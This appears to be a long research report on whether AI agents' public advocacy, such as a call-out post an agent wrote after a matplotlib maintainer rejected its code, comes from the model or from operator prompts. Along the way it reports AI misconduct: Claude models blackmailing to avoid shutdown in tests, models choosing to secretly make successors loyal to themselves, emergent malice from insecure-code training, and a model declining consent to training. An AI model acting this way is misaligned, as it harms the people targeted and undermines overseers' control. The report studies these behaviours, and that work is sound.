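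The October 2025 edition of the Spec also has a fairness rule, in which OpenAI (2025) told the model to apply "the same reasoning and standards across similar situations". In OpenAI's example, a user submits the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem twice, once as Mike and once as Maria. The model breaks the rule if it gives Mike 5 out of 5 and Maria 4.5. OpenAI revised the Spec again in August 2026, and the summary in its *Model Release Notes* doesn't mention a change to the fairness rule or the rule on opinions.

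*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model, Claude. According to the document, it plays a crucial role in training and "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the company aims to train Claude "to be politically even-handed in its responses". One way to be even-handed is to help people on opposite sides equally well, which might mean writing a one-sided essay for each.

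GPT-5.2's refusals may be consistent with OpenAI's rule about opinions. A fact-check by Costello and colleagues rated 91% of their participants' theories as false, and the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The question of whether agents should be able to contribute code is much closer to an ordinary difference of opinion, so a model that follows OpenAI's rule should generally be willing to argue either side.

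Companies could also bias a model on purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if everyone relies on the same few models for persuasion, the companies that make them could skew public debate by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A model's refusal to argue one side may be company policy rather than an accidental result of training.

### Why a forceful argument is weak evidence

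When an operator assigns the position in an advocacy post, a model that leans towards that position would probably write a strong post, but so would a model with no lean and many models that lean the other way. The post is about equally likely in each case, so it is very weak evidence of the model's disposition. GPT-4o followed instructions at rates of 97% and 99%, which shows that a lean may matter little once somebody has assigned a side.

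A refusal is more informative than compliance. When GPT-5.2 argued against a theory that its operator had instructed it to promote, the instruction couldn't explain the model's position. But readers of public posts seldom learn about refusals, because they see only what an agent published.

A model that can argue both sides of a question may still favor one. The standard GPT-4o seemed equally persuasive for and against conspiracy theories when it had permission to lie, but a single instruction about truthfulness made it more than twice as persuasive against them as for them. The weights were the same in both studies, so whether the model favors a side on this subject depends on which instructions we include when we measure it.

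Similar averages can also hide differences in how many people shift by a large amount. In the first study, the average effects were about the same size, but the case against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while the case for it moved only 7% that far.

### Measuring a lean by asymmetry

To test whether a model favors one side on the matplotlib rule, we could give it each instruction from the example many times, with the same facts, and compare how often it writes the post we asked for and how persuasive its posts are. This is the Mike and Maria test with the position changed instead of the name.

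In this example with invented numbers, we request each post 200 times. The model writes the post for keeping the rule 196 times (98%) and the post for dropping it 170 times (85%). The gap is 13 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. With only 20 requests for each side, the margin would be about 17 points, and we couldn't rule out chance as the cause of the gap.

We then show the posts to readers, who rate their agreement with the rule before and after reading. When the model argues the side we assigned, its posts move readers towards that side, by 8 points for keeping the rule and 6 points for dropping it. The four failures on the "keep" side are plain refusals, which don't change readers' ratings. In the 30 failures on the "drop" side, the model defends the rule instead and moves readers 4 points towards keeping it.

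For each side, let c be the share of requests that the model fulfils, s the average effect of those posts, and u the average effect of the rest. The overall effect is:

T = c · s + (1 − c) · u

For keeping the rule, T = 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 0 = 7.8 points. For dropping it, T = 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (−4) = 4.5 points. The model is 3.3 points more effective at defending the rule, partly because it argues that side better and partly because it sometimes won't argue the other. Comparing only the posts it agreed to write would have shown a difference of 2 points.

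The formula also fits the truthfulness study fairly well. GPT-4o argued for the theory in 85.2% of the relevant conversations and raised belief in those by about 7.6 points, which is 64% of the standard model's 11.9-point effect. The remaining conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. The formula therefore gives 0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4, or about 4.3 points, close to the reported 4.6.

A model may also refuse mainly when the assigned case is hard to make, so the posts it does write come from the easier cases. Costello and colleagues therefore limited one comparison to conversations where the model would have argued either side. The case for the theories was still about 3 points weaker, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

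Even a reliable asymmetry may come from the question and not the model. If one side has better evidence, an honest and impartial writer will produce a stronger argument for it. Most conspiracy theories are false, so GPT-4o's weaker case for them under the truthfulness rule is to be expected. Giving the same two tasks to several models, and to people, would help separate the two explanations. If they all do worse at arguing against the matplotlib rule, the case against it may be weaker, or less persuasive to those readers. If only one model does worse, that model is probably biased toward the rule.

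In the fourth conspiracy study, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 17.1 when it argued against, so it was 6.1 points more effective arguing for the conspiracy. Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16.1 points and lowered it by 25.3, so it was 9.2 points more effective arguing against. The researchers assigned participants to models at random, so a general difference in how easy the two sides are to argue can't explain why the models were more effective on opposite sides. Part of Gemini's gap comes from the 12% of conversations in which it did not promote the theory as instructed. The figures measure how well each model argued under these instructions, and they give little reason to conclude that Claude is disposed to promote conspiracy theories.

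Tests like these also don't show which side a model would choose, because the researchers always assign one. A model could accept requests for both sides equally often and argue both equally well, yet defend agents' right to contribute code every time an operator lets it choose the side.

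## What do models say when nobody gives them a position?

Very few published studies let a model choose which side to take in advocacy posts. But several groups have watched what agents do when given no task, and Anthropic regularly interviews its models about their own situation.

### How to measure a default

A good test would give a model a blog and an instruction that names no subject, such as "Write a post about anything" or "You have an hour and can publish here." The researcher would try several such wordings, running each one many times on several models. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote each text would then record whether it argues for a cause and, if so, which side it takes. The results would include runs that produce something unrelated to any cause, such as a recipe, and runs that produce nothing.

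The first of these counts is easy to neglect. Suppose model A takes up a cause in 4% of its runs, and 75% of those posts side with AI agents. Model B takes up a cause in 40% of its runs, and 30% of those side with AI agents. The share of all runs that end in a post for AI agents is:

P(takes up a cause) · P(sides with AI agents, given a cause)

This comes to 3% for model A and 12% for model B, so B writes four times as many pro-AI posts. Someone who collected only the advocacy posts would wrongly think A was the more likely source of them. The posts against AI agents also matter, because if B argues against AI agents in another 30% of its advocacy posts, it tends to write about the subject but favors neither side.

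Studies need to test several wordings because one of them may produce most of the pro-AI posts. Suppose a researcher runs six neutral wordings 50 times each and gets 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and 26 pro-AI posts, an average of 10%. If we treat all 300 runs as independent, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points. But if we want to generalize to other neutral wordings, our sample is only six, and the standard error is 8.4 points. The researcher should report that 26 of the 30 posts came from the sixth wording and that the other five rarely produced any.

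### Agents with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each with the instruction "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each run lasted ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, and the software restarted it with its full history. The agent could store and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who otherwise kept quiet. It could not publish anything.

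Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns: the agent set itself a project, ran experiments on its own workings, or philosophised about its own nature.

| Model | What it did in three runs | Messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Three projects | 2.3 |
| o3 | Three projects | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Philosophised about itself three times | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Two self-experiments, one philosophical run | 8.3 |
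| Gemini 2.5 Pro | One self-experiment, two philosophical runs | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | One of each | 2.0 |

One o3 agent spent its ten cycles developing an algorithm modelled on ant trails, from the first idea to a list of bugs in its own code. An Opus agent began by saying that it was "simultaneously the experiment and the experimenter", then discussed the Ship of Theseus, theories of consciousness and its own finitude.

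All six models had the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain why o3 studied ants and Opus studied itself. That is fairly good evidence that the models differ, but weaker evidence about any one of them, because a model that philosophised in only 37% of runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of doing so in all three. Szeider also ran the models at low temperature, which makes token choice less random and repeated runs more alike. Temperature doesn't fully explain the other models' consistency, though, since Grok's was set to zero and it still did something different each time.

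The operator also had some influence on the conversation. The Opus agent asked what it would mean to win at their exchange, and the operator replied that the game was not infinite, "since I'm mortal". The agent's reflections on finitude followed from that reply.

Agents made themselves the subject in 11 of the 18 runs, but they didn't ask for more capabilities or complain about their limits in any of the 18. They could have asked the operator, whom some agents wrote to about eight times per run. An agent can evidently be interested in its own nature without campaigning for itself. But zero cases in 18 runs would be unsurprising even if the true rate were as high as 15%, and the sample is limited to six models, all from 2025.

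### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent stayed there for thirty hours. Every hour the software reset the island and the agent's session, but the agent kept its memory files. The agents built towers, climbed, drew pictures with the cubes, bowled with the rock and tested how far a thrown block would fly.

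Cloos and colleagues gave these agents a SOUL.md file modelled on OpenClaw's. It described the agent as curious and easily bored, and included the lines "You're becoming someone" and "You have opinions now. Strong ones." They also ran five more agents without the file and report no clear difference in the range of activities.

The comparison can't show that persona files hardly matter, because the five agents also had a much shorter system prompt, which gave little more than the location of their folder and of the instructions for acting in the world. If one of these two differences widened the range and the other narrowed it, the effects could have cancelled out.

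Five agents is also a very small sample, so only a very large effect would show up. Eight of the original thirteen agents recorded climbing the Spire, the island's highest point. If only one of the five had done so, the rate would have dropped from 62% to 20%, but by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time. Similarly, if none of five agents wrote a post for AI rights, the true rate could still be around 45%.

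The measure is the bigger problem for studying advocacy, because Cloos and colleagues counted kinds of activity from a fixed list. An agent with strong opinions and an agent with none can both build a tower, and a line about strong opinions can change very little on an island with no readers and no dispute. Two groups could also do the same kinds of activity but divide their time quite differently, or describe it in a different tone.

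Changing the model seemed to matter more. Five GPT-5.5 agents and five Kimi K2.6 agents had the full prompt and persona file, and both groups did much less. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported drawing a pattern on the ground. Each model also ran inside its own company's coding program, so here too the model wasn't the only thing that changed.

The experiment's findings about individual agents are easier to apply to advocacy. All thirteen started with identical files and the same model, but their behavior diverged. Agent 12 never wrote down the technique for jumping onto platforms and never stood on one in thirty hours. It drew a new figure with the cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions, and it started sessions by checking its list of past figures for one it hadn't done. Anybody who watched only that agent would conclude that Opus 4.7 likes drawing.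 Similarly, an agent that happens to note down a grievance on its first day could keep returning to it, and its blog would suggest a fixed conviction that other copies of the model don't share.

### What models say about AI's own standing

Most current evidence on this comes from system cards, the long reports developers publish about their tests of a new model. Anthropic's cards include a welfare assessment, which examines whether the model might have interests that matter for its own sake. Much of the assessment consists of automated interviews with the model about its circumstances.

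Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic assessed in spring 2026, rated its situation as mildly negative in 43.2% of interviews and mildly positive in 33.8%, according to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. Its recurring complaints included abusive users and its lack of involvement in its training and deployment. Mythos 5.1 was more content, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes its view of its circumstances as mildly positive. It most often raised the concern that its reports might be worthless, because it may answer positively only because of training. It most consistently said that it would not consent to training that shapes those reports.

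That last answer comes close to a position on what developers may do to an AI system, and a post for "AI contributor rights" would not be a large step from it. But in every interview, someone had already raised the subject. Anthropic's observations of the model at work are closer to unprompted behaviour, and in those, almost all negative emotional expression came from failed tasks. A model that objects to its treatment in an interview apparently seldom raises the subject while fixing code, though that work also gives it little occasion to.

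None of these figures measures a lean in favour of AI. A researcher could test for one by describing the matplotlib dispute to a model, assigning no side, and asking for a post about it. The rejected contributor would be an AI agent in half the runs and, in the other half, a human whom the project had excluded under an equally blunt rule. The model would show a lean if it took the contributor's side more often when the contributor was an AI. If it defended both equally often, that would only show sympathy for contributors whose work is rejected unread.

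In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic confirms that the model, retired on 5 January 2026, would publish weekly essays for at least three months in a newsletter called Claude's Corner. In an interview about its retirement, Opus 3 had expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. Staff review the essays and post them by hand without editing them. They can veto an essay but expect to do so rarely.

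The blog is a limited test of what the model says unprompted, because Anthropic decided to publish it, chose the format and set the schedule. The model supplied the subject and the words, but its circumstances strongly influenced the subject. An AI system that has just answered questions about its own retirement and is then given a column will naturally write about being an AI system. *Claude 3 snares itself regular writing gig* (2026) quotes the first essay, in which Opus 3 promised "a window into the 'inner world' of an AI system" and listed the ethics of AI development among its topics. Anthropic had predicted similar topics, including reflections on AI safety and on life in partial retirement. It also planned to vary the prompts, from very minimal ones to ones with past essays or news in the context. Comparing essays written under those different conditions would reveal much more about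 the model's defaults than reading them as a single series.

A very short instruction can also settle what an essay is about. Language Log's *Claude's Declaration of Independence* reproduces an exchange in which Claude offered several directions for a piece, and the person chose "A straight, non-parody piece on what AI autonomy would actually mean." Before writing it, Claude said the essay was "emerging naturally from our conversation". A reader who saw only the essay, or only that remark, could easily mistake the essay for a spontaneous statement.

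### Stable preferences or effects of wording?

Anthropic's strongest evidence for stability is that Mythos 5.1 rated its own situation very consistently across repeated interviews. Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation that studies AI welfare, interviewed its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and found it much less suggestible on these topics than Claude Opus 4, according to the summary *Eleos AI Research*. Anthropic later corrected its account of the Eleos findings, and the summary may reflect the earlier version.

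The best evidence on the other side comes from an extra step in Szeider's study. After the tenth cycle, he replaced the model behind each agent, so the new model inherited a history written by another model. He then asked the new model to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a human's). Every model did this with every history, and each figure below is an average over three histories.

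| Model answering | Rating with its own history | Range across all six sets of histories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| o3 | 1.0 | 1.0 to 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 to 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5.3 | 3.7 to 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.3 | 1.0 to 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 5.0 to 8.3 |

Grok denied having any experience after reading its own history, but claimed to have nearly the full human kind of experience after reading Sonnet's. GPT-5's ratings barely changed. Average ratings ranged from 1.6 to 6.9 across the models that gave them, and from about 2.5 to 7.1 across the histories the models had read. In this experiment, a model's context made about as much difference as which model it was.

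*Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, reports a newer example from Anthropic's assessment. Claude Opus 5 put the chance that it is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally, at 41%. Its estimate fell to between 15% and 35% when its context included the draft system card and extensive internal documents. thezvi calls this stacking the deck. He prefers the higher figures because he thinks models have good reason to suspect they are moral patients, and that a model which doesn't say so has been stopped from saying so.

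The drop doesn't prove that wording alone produced the first answer, though, because the documents contained information about the model, and it is reasonable to revise an estimate after reading relevant information. The same objection applies, less strongly, to Szeider's swap. Grok had no sign that the history was someone else's, so a record full of reported feelings would have looked like evidence about Grok itself. The cleanest test of wording would change the phrasing and keep the information the same.

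The two sides also measure different things. Repeating an interview shows how much an answer varies by chance when the context stays the same, and replacing the history shows how much it changes with the context. In the example with six wordings, anyone who repeated just one of the first five would have found the model consistent. Mythos 5.1 could give the same answer in a hundred interviews and a different one after a week of reading other agents' posts on Moltbook.

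Mythos 5.1's stated concern that training produced its answers is relevant to whether they are true, but much less relevant to the origin of a post, since a view that comes from training can be a disposition of the model whether or not there is any experience behind it. Anthropic says it is uncertain about Claude's consciousness and moral status in the constitution it trains Claude on, so one would expect Claude to give hedged answers on the subject anyway.

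### No prompt is empty

Szeider describes the self-examination he observed as spontaneous, and says that for Opus 4.1 it seems to be a default response to autonomy. Both claims need qualifying, because practically everything the agent had been told was about itself. The prompt opened with "You are an autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration," followed by statements that the agent exists in cycles, that its memories persist between them, and that an operator started and hosts the system. The agent had no web access and no files to work on. Its situation is also familiar from science fiction, where a mind wakes with no purpose and its host is silent. For a model that has learned to continue texts, the word "autonomous" therefore suggests a role to play as well as a set of permissions.

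Cloos and colleagues' full prompt did something similar with "You are a being living in your world." Their reduced prompt dropped that line and was much closer to neutral. But the five agents still had the coding program's standard instructions, two files named after types of memory that psychologists distinguish, and an automatic message to continue whenever they stopped. Because of that message, the agents couldn't do nothing and finish, which is one possible default.

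To test whether the assigned role matters, a researcher could describe the same system as a tool in some runs, an assistant in others and an autonomous agent in the rest, with identical access to the blog. If posts for AI rights appeared only when the system was described as an autonomous agent, the role would explain them. If they appeared at similar rates under all three descriptions, the model would be the better explanation. Removing all the prompt text would be less useful, because the assistant character from post-training would remain, and a blank page is itself an unusual situation for an assistant.

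An OpenClaw agent starts with a default persona file that isn't neutrally worded. A model's default behavior under neutral wording is therefore distinct from its default behavior in an unmodified OpenClaw installation, and people reading agents' posts nearly always see the latter.

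## How could training on human writing make a model an advocate?

A model can write a call-out post, a public text that names someone and accuses them of wrongdoing, even if no developer trained it to campaign. People have written many such posts, and a model that learns to predict human writing learns to produce them too. In the proposed mechanism, pretraining teaches the model the genre, post-training favours a character that would seldom use it, and something in the agent's situation then makes such posts probable again.

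Web text includes complaints from job applicants, club members and programmers who were turned away. In many of these, the writer describes the work, quotes the refusal, finds a case where the same people treated someone else better, guesses at a motive, and ends with a principle and an appeal to readers, in roughly that order. Learning this order helps a model predict such posts, so after a quoted refusal it gives more probability to a comparison or an accusation.

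Post-training then favours a helpful assistant, who would probably thank the maintainer and move on to another bug. But a refusal may closely resemble the opening of a complaint. The matplotlib maintainer closed the agent's request because the task was for human contributors. In human writing, accounts of people being turned away for what they are, rather than for the quality of their work, often use the word "discrimination". A model can continue that pattern with AI agents as the excluded group. This would explain how the agent went from one closed request to "AI contributor rights" without its operator suggesting the idea.

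We can write the mechanism in the notation used earlier, with k standing for a character the model might voice:

P(A | x, c; w) = Σₖ p(k | x, c; w) · P(A | k, x, c; w)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can play only two characters, an assistant and an aggrieved campaigner. After a refusal, it plays the assistant with 97% probability and the campaigner with 3%. The assistant writes a call-out post 0.5% of the time and the campaigner 40% of the time, so the overall probability of a post is 0.97 × 0.005 + 0.03 × 0.4, or about 1.7%. If a persona file about not backing down raises the campaigner's probability to 50%, the overall probability rises to about 20%. A real network contains no such list of characters, so this is only a simplified picture of how a prompt and a trained tendency could combine.

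### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the general version of this idea, which they credit to several earlier writers. They compare a language model to an author who can voice many characters. The model learns these characters in pretraining, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the trained model behaves.

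The most persuasive evidence for the persona view comes from training that had broader effects than anyone intended. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a wish to harm people. On the persona view, training makes the Assistant more like whoever would have written the training examples, and someone who slips security holes into code is probably malicious. The view also implies that the effect should disappear if the users in the training examples ask for insecure code, since writing it then shows only obedience. The effect does disappear, even though the code is the same.

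Another example from Marks and colleagues is closer to advocacy. They gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about not revealing its "secret goal", and it gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. They consider it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal. The model seems to have drawn on what people usually write about AI systems. If the context suggests an AI with a grievance, a model could likewise draw on published arguments about AI rights.

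Marks and colleagues also suggest that advocacy could come from how the model portrays the Assistant. Humans usually see themselves as deserving moral consideration, so a model that draws on human characters may portray the Assistant as having the same view of itself. If the Assistant also seems to have been mistreated, the model may portray it as resentful. This is a prediction from the theory, not an experimental result. They add that, in their experience, Claude Opus 4.6 does not express resentment towards Anthropic, though it has expressed discomfort with being a commercial product.

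Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the theory covers. In one test, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue a user's message about a coin flip. Heads meant the model would get a harmless probability problem, and tails meant it would be asked to help poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, even though it was writing as the user, not the Assistant. Across many versions of the test, the network gave the two outcomes about equal probability before post-training. Post-training had therefore changed more than how the model writes the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues discuss several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, and that the network has acquired preferences of its own. They also expect that much heavier post-training could make the theory less accurate.

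### Character in a model's internal activity

Each layer of a model's network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token the model reads or writes. Researchers can look for fixed patterns of change across these numbers, called directions, that go with a trait. Chen and colleagues (2025) found such directions, which they called persona vectors, for traits including "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues' summary of the work, adding a vector to the activations causes the matching behaviour, and training data, system prompts and examples in the conversation can all strengthen or weaken it.

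That last result makes it harder to tell whether advocacy comes from the operator or the model. If a persona file and a round of training can both push a model along the same direction, a high reading on that direction shows that the model has taken on a certain character, but not what caused it to.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped a much wider range of characters in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five different system prompts per role. They kept the answers that expressed the role and averaged the activations over them to get one vector per role. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers. The axis is the difference between two averages:

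a = (average for the default Assistant) − (average over the role vectors)

In all three models, roles differed most along a direction close to this one. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were near the Assistant's end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. Zealots and narcissists were among the roles least similar to the default in both Gemma and Llama. Lu and colleagues also ran the analysis on Gemma before post-training and found nearly identical main directions, which suggests that they formed during pretraining.

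To steer a model, they replaced its activations h at a middle layer with h + αa at every token, where α sets the strength and sign. Pushing a model away from the Assistant made it more willing to take on a role completely, to the point of no longer calling itself an AI. Pushing further often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Pushing towards the Assistant made the model more helpful and less likely to cause harm. Because they changed the activations directly, the results show that the axis affects the model's character and doesn't just correlate with it.

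Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. The models stayed close to it during coding and other bounded tasks, but drifted away when users were distressed or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. An agent that fixes bugs should therefore stay close to its default, but one that reads a refusal about its own nature might not. Nobody recorded the activations of the agent in the matplotlib case, and a model could also write a call-out post while still acting as the Assistant, if it believed it was defending fairness. With an open model, a researcher could test this by tracking its position on the axis as it reads a refusal and writes a reply. Even so, that position would leave out a lot, because differences between personas explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat answers.

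### Changing the training text

To find out whether particular text affects a model's conduct, researchers have to change the text and train again. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with writing about AI. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text apiece. One model received ordinary text. Another received text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. The other two received the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and stories. These documents showed AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well in them for the other.

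The researchers then described 4,174 situations to each model and offered two actions, one aligned (in keeping with what people want from an AI system) and one misaligned. In one situation, an AI designs its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own values. Most of the situations came from articles, and the synthetic documents covered similar ones. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

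| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing between two options would give 50%, so the models in the first and third rows had at most a weak preference. The drop to 9% is much harder to dismiss, and the textbook result shows that it extended to situations the documents hadn't covered. But all the questions had the same two-choice format, and the researchers trained each model only once.

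Part of the effect lasted through post-training. With a system prompt that called for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training text included well-behaved AI. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaving AI also behaved better than the ordinary one, so bad examples in the training text do not always produce bad conduct. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily remove a behaviour that the model has already learned to recognise.

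OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a larger scale. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, the researchers trained a model similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini on about 230,000 documents of one kind or the other. They then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. On the two-choice questions, the models differed in the expected order, but by less than before. In most of the chat tests, the two sets of documents led to similar results. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the category that includes writing a blog post as an agent, the averages did not differ significantly.

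Anthropic had better results with different documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI that is about to be shut down can blackmail the person responsible. Training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of admirable AI characters reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards good outcomes. Anthropic's documents may have worked better because many of them described the character it wanted Claude to have, whereas those OpenAI tested were about various AI systems choosing between good and bad actions. But the companies also used different models, tests and training, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

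Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how easily later training can undo such effects. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs, and trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter for doing this fairly. They then trained it on 8,192 sample decisions in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. In later tests where the fair crew was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the sample decisions with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut this to 13%, although the model's answers to questions about the charter still endorsed it about as much as before. Baines and colleagues mostly ran each version once, and the task was simple, but the drop from 90% to 13% is very large.

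Their result gives reason to doubt that interviews predict conduct. A model may give sympathetic answers about AI rights and never act on them, or act on them without giving such answers. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a similar split in earlier work from Anthropic, in which ordinary post-training made a model behave safely in chat while its misconduct persisted in agentic tasks.

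### Where post-training runs out

Pretraining may matter most in situations that post-training barely covered. Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why Claude 4 models blackmailed people. Almost all of the relevant post-training was chats without tools, so when the model acted as an agent, it relied on what it had learned from pretraining and responded as if the test were the start of a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude. OpenClaw agents usually have their own names, which could weaken the influence of the trained character in the same way.

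*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a synthetic experiment that fits this explanation. The researchers varied the share of pretraining data that contained one kind of response, then trained the model to misbehave in one narrow area and measured how far the misbehavior spread. On the easiest task, the share made almost no difference. On the hardest, raising it from about a third to all of the data roughly doubled the spread, from 7% to 15%. Few models have probably had much training on how to respond when they are refused for not being human, so an agent in that position might depend unusually heavily on pretraining.

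Post-training can also encourage protest directly. Kutasov and colleagues generated training examples using a hidden instruction, then removed the instruction before training so that the model would learn the behavior without it. The most effective instruction was to respond to an unjust rule by "advocating loudly for the changing of that rule" while leaving the final decision to humans. Training with it cut misconduct in their tests from 22% to about 3%. They did not measure whether the model became more likely to protest in public. Still, training a model to object openly instead of sabotaging its users could make it object more often, including on a blog.

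### From "in the data" to "because of the data"

Practically every large model has been trained on call-out posts, so their presence in the training data can't explain why one model writes them and another doesn't. The same data contain polite withdrawals and public apologies. The idea that models reproduce behavior found in their training data fits the matplotlib agent's attack, its later apology, and the silence of any agent that accepts a rejection equally well, so we can't use it to predict which will occur.

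A direct test would train two models that differ only in whether their data include call-out posts, then give both the same refusal and the same persona file many times. None of the experiments above did this. The model trained without call-out posts might still learn to write one from court filings, novels and letters to newspapers. Similarly, Tice and colleagues' filtered model still chose the misaligned action in 31% of the article questions.

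Some press coverage of the blackmail research presents a plausible cause as an established one. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) says the company "has traced" the behaviour to that source. Anthropic had shown that adding stories about well-behaved AI reduces blackmail, which doesn't establish that stories about evil AI caused it. Removing the suspected text and retraining, as Tice and colleagues did, is a better test of the cause.

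Researchers can also try to trace a particular output to particular documents, which they call training data attribution. The influence of a document z on a post y is the difference that z made to the post's probability:

influence of z = log p(y | x, c; w) − log p(y | x, c; w₋z)

Here w₋z are the weights that the same training would have produced without z. Calculating this exactly requires retraining the model for every document, and a single run of Tice and colleagues' small models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Researchers instead estimate it from how each document would have adjusted the weights. They can use these estimates to identify documents that made a post more probable, such as essays on AI rights or old quarrels between programmers.

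Such a list would not settle where the matplotlib post came from, even if somebody could produce it. When thousands of documents teach the same pattern, each can have a tiny influence because removing it alone changes almost nothing, even though together they matter a great deal. The calculation also holds the instructions c fixed, so it can rank documents against one another but can't show whether the post would have appeared without the persona file. And finding the source of a phrase such as "Judge the code, not the coder" would explain some of the wording but not the decision to publish.

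Outsiders can't investigate this for most agents because they need both the weights and the training data, and companies that sell access to closed models normally release neither. Some models have public weights but private training data, which allows work like Lu and colleagues' but not a search of the data. Tice and colleagues released both, but their models are too weak to run as agents.

### Whether a script on request counts as a disposition

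One could object that all this describes a capacity, not a disposition. If the campaigner appears only when a persona file calls for it, the operator chose the character and the model only imitated it. The objection holds in that case, as it did for Llama's rudeness on request.

However, a model's weights determine how strongly it responds to the persona file. In the example with invented numbers, the file raised the campaigner's probability from 3% to 50% and the chance of a call-out post to about 20%. Suppose the same file raises the campaigner's probability in another company's model from 3% to only 5%. That model's chance of a call-out post is then about 2.5%. The operator did the same thing in both cases, so the difference comes from the weights.

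Li and colleagues make this idea precise by calling a persona inaccessible if the model's average expression of it stays below a chosen limit for every prompt that requests it, on every relevant question. They also developed a method that edits a model's weights to make a persona less accessible. Across six models and five personas, including a sycophantic one and an "evil" one, the edited models expressed the unwanted persona less under the same kinds of prompts, though their general abilities declined moderately. Developers can therefore change how easily a persona file brings out a character, so this depends on training as well as on the file.

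This reply also has a weakness, because developers train models to follow nearly every kind of instruction, and a model that readily plays a campaigner may play a pirate or a patient clerk just as readily. To show a leaning towards advocacy, a researcher would have to compare how much instruction the model needs before it answers a refusal with a call-out post and how much it needs before it answers in one of those other roles. If a single line about standing firm is enough to produce the call-out post, while the other roles take a page of directions, the model has a tendency towards advocacy that its general training to follow instructions doesn't explain.

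## How much depends on the persona file and how much on the model?

To find out how much direction a model needs before it writes a call-out post, researchers have to change the persona file and the model separately. Wilson, Dang and colleagues did this with thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook (*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, 2026). They measured how the agents wrote and where they took part, but not which positions the agents argued for.

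### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

The control agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with OpenClaw's default persona file (SOUL.md) and rules. Of the other twelve agents, four had a different SOUL.md, four ran on a different model, and four had extra rules in AGENTS.md about how freely they could act and whether they kept a memory. None could edit its own SOUL.md. A scheduled job started each agent about every 20 minutes for a week, or roughly 400 sessions per agent.

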